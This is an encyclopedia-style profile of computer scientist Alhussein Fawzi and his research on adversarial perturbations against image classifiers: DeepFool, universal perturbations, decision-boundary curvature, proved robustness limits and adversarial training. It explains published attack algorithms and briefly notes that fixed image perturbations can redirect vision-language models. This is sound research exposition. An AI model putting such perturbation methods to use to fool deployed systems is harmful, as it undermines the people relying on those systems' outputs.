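# Alhussein Fawzi: the robustness of neural classifiers and the search for new algorithms

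## How fooling perturbations are found, and what they show about a network's geometry

Alhussein Fawzi is a computer scientist who has studied why image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person, and how machine learning can discover new algorithms. He did his doctoral work with Pascal Frossard at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL). By May 2017 he was at the vision laboratory of the University of California, Los Angeles, and he later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, a conference, credits him with more than 30 papers, including two in *Nature* (2022 and 2023) on finding algorithms and mathematical results with machine learning. He has since left DeepMind. Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, names him as co-founder and chief executive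 of Hiverge, which builds AI for designing algorithms.

Fawzi's early work grew out of a discovery about neural networks that classify images. These networks take a picture's pixel values and return one of a fixed set of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's prediction arbitrarily by altering the picture in a carefully chosen way, too slightly to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on different images, so the errors were not peculiar to one training run.

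Fawzi and his co-authors treated the search for fooling perturbations as a problem in geometry. A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector r that moves the point x across a boundary. The classifier's robustness at x, written Δ(x), is the length of the shortest such vector, which is the distance from x to the nearest boundary. Length usually means the l2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The main alternative, the l-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value.

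Distance can also be measured along a path of geometric transformations. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured how far an image must be rotated, shifted and rescaled along such a path before the classifier changes its label. They found that two classifiers of similar accuracy could tolerate different amounts of transformation, and that deeper convolutional networks tolerated more.

### DeepFool

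Computing Δ(x) for a real network is hard, and in 2015 there were two main ways to estimate it. Szegedy's group solved a series of optimisation problems for each picture, which was slow. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is quick but crude. It takes one step that changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed a fast method that is nearly as accurate as possible when the boundary is almost flat.

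It starts from a case with an exact answer. Take a classifier with two labels that computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and picks the label by the sign of the score. Its boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the shortest way there is along the perpendicular. The smallest perturbation is therefore

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with x = (3, 4), w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), a vector of length 4. The new point, (0.6, 0.8), has a score of exactly zero. To get it over the line, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which in this example brings the score to −0.4.

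When a classifier has more than two labels, each other label has its own boundary with the current one. For a linear classifier, the distance to that boundary is the gap between the two labels' scores divided by ‖w_k − w_c‖, where w_k and w_c are the weight vectors of the other label and the current one. DeepFool computes all these distances and projects the input onto the nearest boundary, which may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring label. For example, if one label trails by 1 point and the gap closes by 1 point per unit of distance, its boundary is 1 unit away. If another label trails by 2 points but the gap closes by 4 points per unit, its boundary is only half a unit away.

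A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so no formula gives the distance from a picture to the nearest one. DeepFool replaces the network near the current point with its linear approximation, using the gradients of the scores with respect to the pixels as the weight vectors. It moves the picture by the smallest step that would change the label under that approximation, then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the network's label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. With two labels, the procedure amounts to Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

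They compared the three methods on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the average size of the perturbation as a share of the picture's l2 norm, and the time to compute one perturbation. The slow method has no entry for ImageNet because it did not scale to a dataset that large.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Method of Szegedy and colleagues |
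|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0%, 220 ms | 13%, 50 ms | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3%, 1,100 ms | 12%, 180 ms | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | – |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the slow optimisation, and found them more than thirty times faster. Its perturbations were also smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, but part of that gap comes from the set-up. The fast gradient sign method used one step size for the whole test set, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 percent of the pictures, so a picture close to the boundary was changed as much as one far away. It also changed every pixel equally, which is inefficient when perturbations are measured in the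 l2 norm. In the l-infinity norm, DeepFool's advantage on the small networks shrinks from a factor of roughly 3.5 to 5 to a factor of about 2 to 3.

The accuracy of robustness measurements affected the conclusions. When the group retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign examples, measuring robustness with that same method exaggerated the effect of the retraining. It also missed a loss of robustness after the first round, which DeepFool detected.

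### How close DeepFool comes to the true distance

DeepFool is a heuristic that takes greedy steps, and it is not guaranteed to move the picture across the boundary at the closest point. The length of a perturbation that changes the label is therefore only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, which may be much nearer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Frontiers* about all gradient-based attacks that search for a minimum-norm perturbation.

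DeepFool's bound turned out to be loose on larger networks. A minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), a follow-up co-written by DeepFool's first author, tested DeepFool's perturbations for both properties. Most of them still fooled a CIFAR-10 network after the researchers shortened them by several percent, so they had overshot the boundary. They were even further from meeting it at a right angle. The cosine between the perturbation and the network's gradient at its end point, which should be close to 1, was 0.89 for the small LeNet but only 0.14 for ResNet-18, a deeper and more modern network.

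Once DeepFool reaches the boundary, SuperDeepFool projects the whole perturbation onto the perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and starts again from there if the result no longer changes the label. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, this correction reduced the median perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09, so DeepFool had overstated that network's typical robustness more than threefold. SuperDeepFool used 37 gradient computations per picture, compared with DeepFool's 23. Several competing attacks reached 0.10, using between 100 and 1,000 gradient computations.

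A wider comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), gave a similar result. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the network, and scored them by how closely they matched the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each picture, with 100 as a perfect match. In the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6 in one software library and 32.3 in another, while an attack called DDN scored 92.9. The first DeepFool implementation used only about a quarter of the permitted passes and finished in 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN. The second used about 80 percent of the passes and took 318 seconds. DeepFool's scores are low partly because it stops as soon as the label changes. Better tools now exist for measuring the size of the smallest perturbation, as opposed to quickly finding one that fools the network.

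No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every picture, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds. They also recommend reporting the share of pictures that survive at every perturbation size, because networks' rankings can change with the size chosen. When they varied the size on CIFAR-10, 17 defended networks moved by at least five places under the l2 norm. Plotting the share against perturbation size shows the distribution of the distances Δ(x) that DeepFool was designed to estimate.

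### One perturbation for most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked whether a single perturbation could fool a network on most pictures, and built an algorithm to search for one, using DeepFool as its inner step.

The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training pictures one by one. If adding v changes the label of the current picture, the algorithm moves on. If not, it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra change that moves this picture across the boundary, and adds that change to v. It then projects v back to the permitted size, by shortening v to the maximum length in the l2 norm or by clipping the change to each pixel in the l-infinity norm. It repeats these passes until v fools a chosen share of the set. The algorithm looks for any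 universal perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one, and shuffling the pictures produces a different v each time.

On ImageNet the group computed v from 10,000 training pictures, ten per class on average, and limited its norm to about 4 percent of a typical picture's. They then added v to the 50,000 validation pictures, which they had not used to compute it. The table shows the percentage whose label changed. The last column uses the single perturbation computed for the network VGG-19.

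| Network | Own perturbation, l2 | Own perturbation, l-infinity | VGG-19's perturbation, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6 | 93.3 | 57.2 |
| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 58.0 |

These figures count changed labels, whether or not the original label was correct. A perturbation computed from only 500 training pictures, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of the validation set. Most of the altered pictures received one of a few dominant labels, and the group suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

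Perturbations transferred between architectures, but unevenly. VGG-19's perturbation fooled every other network more than half the time, while GoogLeNet's fooled them between 39 and 46 percent of the time. An attacker who knows nothing about the target would therefore have a fair chance of fooling it with a perturbation computed on another network.

A single fixed image perturbation can also redirect the output of vision-language models, which take both text and images as input, across many inputs, at least when the attacker can compute gradients through the model. These perturbations have transferred less reliably to models with hidden weights, so results on open models do not show how vulnerable the closed models of 2025 and 2026 are.

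### Why a universal perturbation exists

If the boundaries near different pictures faced in unrelated directions, no fixed vector should fool a network much more often than random noise does. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, at the permitted l2 size, their universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85 percent of the pictures and a random vector fooled it on 10 percent. Random noise has to be about ten times larger to fool the network on most pictures, because the required size grows with the square root of the number of pixel values.

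Their first explanation concerned the perpendiculars to the boundary. The smallest perturbation that fools the network on a picture is perpendicular to the boundary, so the group collected these vectors for many pictures and asked how many dimensions they filled. The singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each successive direction, fell off quickly. Most of the perpendiculars lay near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the picture space. A random combination of the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of a fresh set of pictures, almost four times the rate for ordinary noise but less than half the rate the algorithm achieved.

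*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) begins with a theorem for decision boundaries that are flat near each picture. Suppose every picture is at distance 1 from its boundary, and the perpendiculars to the boundaries lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then some vector of length at most √(e·m)/δ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the pictures, if one may choose for each picture whether to add or subtract it. For a linear classifier with L labels, m is only L − 1. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of labels, and the bound is too weak to explain why perturbations as small as the observed ones work.

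What the flat model leaves out is curvature. A person walking parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but will reach a wall that curves round in front. In the same way, a sideways step in picture space crosses the boundary if the boundary bends towards the picture in that direction, which the group calls positive curvature. Their second theorem assumes a shared subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every picture, the boundary has curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. Some vector of length at most

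κ⁻¹ √(2 log(2/δ)/m) + κ^(−1/2)

then fools at least a share 1 − δ − β of the pictures. The theorem makes no assumption about the perpendiculars. To give a sense of scale, take κ = 0.25, m = 50 and δ = 0.1. The bound is about 3.4 times the distance to the boundary, whereas the square root of the dimension for a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 pixel values, is about 55.

According to the theorem, random vectors from the curved subspace should be universal perturbations. The group tested this on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature of the boundary near 100 training pictures, kept the most positively curved directions, and drew random vectors from the subspace they span. At one fifth of the size that random noise needs, these vectors fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of unseen pictures. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 pictures for a comparable rate, and vectors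 from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse. This is good evidence that curvature is the cause, since the method never optimises for fooling, but it comes from a small network. For ImageNet networks, the paper shows cross-sections of the boundary, which bend in the predicted way along universal perturbations but are nearly flat along random directions.

The curved directions partly coincide between networks, which would explain why perturbations transfer. They also explain why retraining VGG-F on pictures with universal perturbations did not fix the problem. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7 to 76.2 percent, then rose to 80.0 percent after a second round, because training against a few directions leaves the rest of the subspace available. The 2017 paper proposed suppressing the whole subspace during training, an idea that later became curvature regularization.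 A study from outside the group, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), repeated the curvature analysis and confirmed that different pictures largely share the same positively curved directions.

### Connected regions with mostly flat edges

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the pictures a network gives the same label form a single connected region rather than thousands of scattered fragments, even though small changes to a picture can easily change its label. They took two pictures with the same label and tried to join them by a path that never leaves the label's region. If the straight line between them strayed outside, they moved its midpoint back into the region by the smallest possible change, then repeated the process on each half.

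On CaffeNet they tried 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary validation pictures. In the second, one was a picture of something else that a perturbation had pushed into the label's region, and in the third, one was random noise perturbed in the same way. They found a path every time, so even an image that gets the label only because of an adversarial perturbation belongs to the same connected region as the genuine ones. The regions are not convex, though. A blend of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80 percent of the time, but a blend of five or more usually did not.

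This is a sampling result for one network, and the group checked each path only at sampled points. Other work supports it. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89 percent of the straight lines between correctly classified ship pictures stay within the "ship" region, and that chains of such lines connect every pair. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) restates a proof that every region is connected if the layers never widen from input to output, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The proof does not cover CaffeNet, whose activation function returns zero for all negative inputs.

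Fawzi and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for two networks. It was close to zero along the great majority of directions. The few strongly curved directions were again common to different pictures, and they were the ones that mattered for robustness. The group then measured what fraction of a perturbation's length lies within the 200 leading shared directions. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, which is what chance predicts for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. Adversarial perturbations scored 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other. The difference between two natural pictures scored about 0.1, which fits the finding that straight lines between pictures tend to stay inside a region.

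So the boundary is flat nearly everywhere, and the vulnerability is concentrated where it curves. The boundary also bends away from natural pictures more than towards them. It bends the opposite way when seen from a picture that has just crossed it, and the group used this difference to detect adversarial examples. The sign of the average curvature separated original from perturbed pictures in 93 to 97 percent of cases on the CIFAR-10 networks, although the paper's text and table disagree about which sign belongs to which group. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95 percent accurate for GoogLeNet, and it recovered the original label for 92 percent of perturbed pictures on GoogLeNet and 74 percent on VGG-19. However, the detector depends on the perturbed picture lying just past the boundary, and its accuracy fell when the researchers multiplied the perturbations by two or five, which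 an attacker can also do.

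## What can be proved about the limits of robustness

Measuring how close the data lie to the boundaries of trained networks does not show whether a better classifier could keep its boundaries far from the data. Between 2015 and 2018, Fawzi and several co-authors proved upper limits on robustness that hold for any training method. The first limits covered linear and quadratic classifiers, and the last covered every classifier, assuming the data come from a smooth generative model.

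### Limits for simple classifiers

The starting point was a problem with two labels. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) took two equally common classes and a linear classifier without an intercept, meaning that its score is w·x with no constant added. They proved that

average robustness ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pictures of the two classes, M is an upper bound on the norm of the pictures, and R is the error rate. If the classifier makes no errors, the average distance to the boundary, |w·x| / ‖w‖, is half the gap between the class means, measured along w, and that cannot exceed half the full distance between them. A misclassified picture enters the average with the wrong sign, and the term 2MR covers the correction.

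The average images of two classes are often close together, because the objects in each class appear in many positions and poses. The boundary of an accurate linear classifier must then be close to the data.

The paper illustrates this with pictures of √d by √d pixels that show a single line of brightness 1 on a background of 0. In one class the line is vertical and a small value a is added to every pixel. In the other class the line is horizontal and the same value is subtracted from every pixel. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels, but it uses only total brightness and ignores the direction of the line. Its robustness is √d·a, the most the bound allows for a linear classifier that makes no errors. (The classifier's intercept changes the last term of the bound to 4MR, but that term is zero when R is zero.) For 2 × 2 pictures with a = 0.05, the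 robustness is 0.1, while the pictures have a norm of about 1.4.

A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation. If the pixels of a 2 × 2 picture are numbered from top to bottom, x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, the score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one. The subtractions cancel the added brightness. To change the label, an attacker has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71. That is seven times what the linear classifier tolerates, and it visibly alters the line.

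Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations exist because classifiers are too inflexible for their tasks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had attributed them to the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks. The two explanations overlap, since linear classifiers are inflexible. But under the 2015 bound, linearity does no harm when the class means are far apart, so the problem is a poor match between classifier and task.

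The paper's experiments fit this account better on handwritten digits than on photographs. On MNIST, with pictures scaled to norm 1, a linear classifier separating 4s from 5s had an average robustness of 0.08, compared with 0.24 for a cubic classifier and 0.32 for the most flexible one tested. On CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, the linear classifier scored 0.04, the quadratic 0.03 and the cubic 0.04, even though the nonlinear ones were clearly more accurate. Fawzi and his co-authors suggested that still more flexible classifiers or better training might help. The linear bound is also loose here, because the linear classifier mislabelled 14.5 percent of the training pictures. That makes 2MR alone 0.29, seven times the measured robustness.

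### Why random noise does so little

For the linear digit classifier, random noise could reach a size of 0.97 before it changed the label in more than 1 percent of random directions, about twelve times the adversarial figure of 0.08. Only movement perpendicular to a flat boundary brings a picture closer to it. In d dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so random noise must be about √d times longer than the adversarial perturbation to cover the same distance. The theorem in the 2015 paper includes constants that depend on how often the label is allowed to change. For 784-pixel digits and the 1 percent threshold, it puts the ratio between about 8.6 and 19, a range that includes the measured ratio of 12.

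In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied cases between random and adversarial noise. They drew a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and let the attacker choose the worst perturbation within it. A unit vector perpendicular to the decision boundary has a projection of length about √(m/d) onto such a subspace, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. Random noise corresponds to m = 1, and the ordinary adversarial case to m = d. If the subspace has 1 percent of the input's dimensions, the factor is 10. If minute perturbations can fool a network, perturbations ten times larger may still be invisible.

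The law is proved for flat boundaries and extends to curved ones if the curvature is small enough. The paper measures curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, with a smaller ball meaning greater curvature. The curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary must be no more than about 0.2·m/d, which is 0.002 when the subspace has 1 percent of the dimensions. The authors could not measure this quantity for real networks, and relied on cross-sections of the boundary that looked nearly flat. The stronger evidence is that on four networks, from LeNet to VGG-19, the average perturbation was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the size the law predicts, for subspaces as small as 1 percent of the dimensions. In one demonstration, the group built a fooling perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled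 the altered picture a pineapple, although the perturbation was invisible.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi extended the analysis in 2018 to noise drawn uniformly from an lp ball and to Gaussian noise.

### A limit for every classifier

The most general result comes from *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018). It holds for any classifier and requires conditions only on the data. Each picture is g(z), where g is a generative model and z is a latent vector of k independent standard Gaussian numbers. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L.

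The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum amount a set grows when one adds every point within a distance t of it. If the set holds a share Φ(a) of the probability, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the enlarged set holds at least Φ(a + t). A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface, grows by exactly this minimum. If a set holds half the probability, enlarging it by a distance of 2 brings its share to at least 97.7 percent, in any number of dimensions.

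Now suppose that no label covers more than half the data. Pick one label and consider the latent vectors of all the others, which hold at least half the probability. Enlarging that set by η/L covers nearly all of the chosen label's latent vectors too. Nearly every picture with the chosen label therefore has a latent vector within η/L of one with a different label, and moving there changes the picture by at most η. Adding up over the labels gives

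P(robustness ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

For η = 2L, the right-hand side is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or about 0.83. So at least 83 percent of pictures have a perturbation no larger than 2L that changes their label. Whether 2L is small depends on the norm of the pictures. A latent vector has a typical length of about √k. If we scale the pictures to have the same average norm and L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is 20 percent of that norm when k is 100, but only 2 percent when k is 10,000. The theorem therefore implies small perturbations only if the latent space has many dimensions and L is far below √k.

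The most robust classifiers under this model have flat boundaries in latent space, though those boundaries may be highly curved in picture space. Classifiers with fragmented regions are much less robust. If two labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard in a 100-dimensional latent space, with cells of side 1, more than 99 percent of latent vectors lie within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4 percent for a single flat boundary through the centre.

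The perturbations in this proof lead to other pictures that the generator can produce, so the theorem limits what the paper calls in-distribution robustness. An attacker who can change pixels freely may find a smaller perturbation, but a second theorem shows that this freedom need not help much. Any classifier can be turned into a new one that finds the generated picture nearest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for it. If a perturbation of length r changes the new classifier's answer, the generated picture it finds is at most r from the perturbed input, and so at most 2r from the unperturbed picture. The original classifier gives these two pictures different labels. The new classifier's unconstrained robustness is therefore at least half the original classifier's in-distribution robustness.

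A third theorem shows that perturbations can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, and no label covers more than ½ − δ of it, the same perturbation fools both on at least the share of pictures given earlier, minus 2δ. With η = 2L and 5 percent disagreement, that is about 73 percent. The paper also shows that if a generator only approximates the real data, the limit on average robustness rises by at most the distance between the generated and real distributions.

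Fawzi and his coauthors estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a generator with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the perturbation size, as a share of the average norm, within which a quarter of the pictures change label. The latent-space row gives the size of the change to the latent vector z rather than to the picture.

| Measure | Estimated limit | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet with adversarial training |
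|---|---|---|---|---|
| In latent space | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| In-distribution | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Unconstrained | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

Even the adversarially trained network, which learned from perturbed pictures, falls short of the limit by a factor of 12 when perturbed pictures must stay in-distribution and by a factor of 50 when they need not. The limit of 0.10 is an estimate because it depends on the generator's smoothness, which was measured by searching for large changes around 100 latent vectors. The latent-space limit doesn't depend on that measurement, and the gap there is only about fourfold.

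### When a changed label is not an error

The theorem covers every change of label, including correct ones. It applies even to a perfect classifier, whose label changes exactly where the true class does. For such a classifier, most pictures lie within 2L of a picture that belongs to another class, which is not a fault in the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, note that the distinction between correct and incorrect changes hardly matters for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, because the true class almost never changes. That is reasonable for a perturbation of 0.2 percent of a picture's norm, but less obviously so for one of 10 percent.

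Other researchers have proved limits that count an attack as successful only if the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved one in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) for data spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised it to any distribution with concentration of measure, meaning that almost every point lies close to any set holding a sizeable share of the probability. An attacker succeeds on every input that can be changed into one the classifier gets wrong, so the success rate is at least the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of an error. For standard Gaussian data, an error rate of 1 percent guarantees that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, in any number of dimensions. The theorem sets no limit for a classifier that makes no errors.

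### Whether real images meet the assumptions

These results apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out in the way that the theorems require. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed that pictures fill the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a class less than half the cube, the share of that class that is already misclassified or lies within ε of another label is at least

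1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. For U = 1 and ε = 1 this is 99.3 percent, in a cube whose diagonal is about 55 for CIFAR-10-sized pictures. But U = 1 describes pictures of pure static, spread evenly through the cube. Real classes occupy tiny parts of it, which makes U enormous and can push the bound below zero.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that tightly packed data can permit robustness. A classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. If each class is concentrated in its own small region, and these regions are more than about 2ε apart,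 a robust classifier exists. It assigns each region's label to every point within ε of that region.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for this packing in photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They drew the smallest box around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation, and found that the box's volume fell at least exponentially as resolution rose. With these volumes, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is negative. The boxes are rough evidence, because the researchers needed at least 30,000 pictures per class and made them by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals, sometimes only 300 of them. Copies of so few originals probably fill less space than the real class would.

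The 2018 theorem of Fawzi and colleagues can still apply when images are tightly packed, because the pictures from a generator with 100 latent dimensions already occupy zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional space. Gaps between the classes are a more serious problem, because a smooth generator cannot go from cats to dogs without producing pictures in between. If real classes are well separated, the generator g must either change very steeply, which makes L large and the limit weak, or use a different function for each class, which breaks the smoothness assumption.

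Yet vulnerability grows with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90 percent of pictures. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this fell about sixfold for pictures of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. It would have fallen 39-fold if the total distance needed to fool a network had stayed constant as the number of pixels grew, as concentration arguments suggest. The researchers leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the design of the networks.

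### How much concentration explains

A limit far above the measured robustness cannot explain why existing networks are so fragile. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this gap without using a generator. They searched real datasets for a set of errors that grows as little as possible when expanded to include nearby pictures. Their method covers dense clusters of pictures with boxes and places all the errors outside them.

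On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel in the l-infinity norm, a search found a set holding 14.2 percent of the pictures that grew to 29.2 percent. An adversarially trained network with a similar error rate, 12.7 percent, failed on 53.0 percent under attack. Concentration therefore accounts for at most about 15 of the 40 percentage points that the attack added, and a better search could lower that share. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the gap was small, with the set growing to 8.3 percent and an adversarially trained network failing on 10.7 percent. A classifier could in principle make errors only within these sets, but nobody has trained one that does, and doing so may be infeasible.

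Later estimates agree. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) reports that robustly trained networks fall far below the limit even when a separate generator models each class. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses a more accurate search and finds error sets that grow even less. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit must account for the labels, which concentration ignores. The theorems are still useful as baselines, and researchers apply the same geometry to narrower cases, such as convolutional networks with random weights in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep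 learning, concludes that the sphere theorems probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves.

A further difficulty is that people seem to recognise objects despite small changes to a picture. Fawzi and colleagues answered that their theorem covers people too, since a person who labels pictures is a classifier. If natural images come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, small perturbations must exist that change human judgements. If people are robust, natural images do not come from such a generator. Fawzi and colleagues saw no contradiction yet, because with 100 latent dimensions the limit is large enough for people to be robust. They also pointed out that the theorem limits a perturbation's norm, which is a poor guide to whether a person would notice it. Pal and colleagues take human robustness as given and infer that natural classes are tightly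 packed. If they are right, robust classifiers can exist for natural images, though their theorem gives no general method for finding one.

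## Training networks to resist perturbations

The theorems allow for classifiers that are much more robust than existing networks. At DeepMind, Fawzi co-wrote three papers in 2018 and 2019 on narrowing this gap through training. Two were about getting the effect of adversarial training, the most successful defence of the time, with less computation. The third was about finding more images to train on.

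### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its loss ℓ, a measure of error that grows as the network gives the true label a lower probability. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst perturbed version of each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ]

The perturbation δ may change each pixel value by at most ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 units on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after an attack within this limit.

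Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total change to the permitted range. Each step also requires computing another gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

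Training with fewer attack steps saves time but can cause gradient masking. The network then resists weak attacks only because its gradients point them in the wrong direction, and perturbations that fool it still exist within the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against one, two, four, eight and sixteen steps of PGD. The networks trained with one or two steps labelled about 84 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, but none after a strong attack. Four steps gave a robust accuracy of 45.9 percent, and sixteen steps only 46.1 percent.

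Rounding can also cause masking. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the standard loss is so small that a computer stores it as zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its robust accuracy was 79.7 percent against an attack that used the standard loss, but 40.2 percent once they added attacks that avoid the problem.

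### Penalising curvature

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied how adversarial training changes a network's geometry. They took networks already trained to classify pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers) and trained them a little longer on pictures perturbed by DeepFool. They measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test pictures, using the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The extra training had sharply reduced the curvature.

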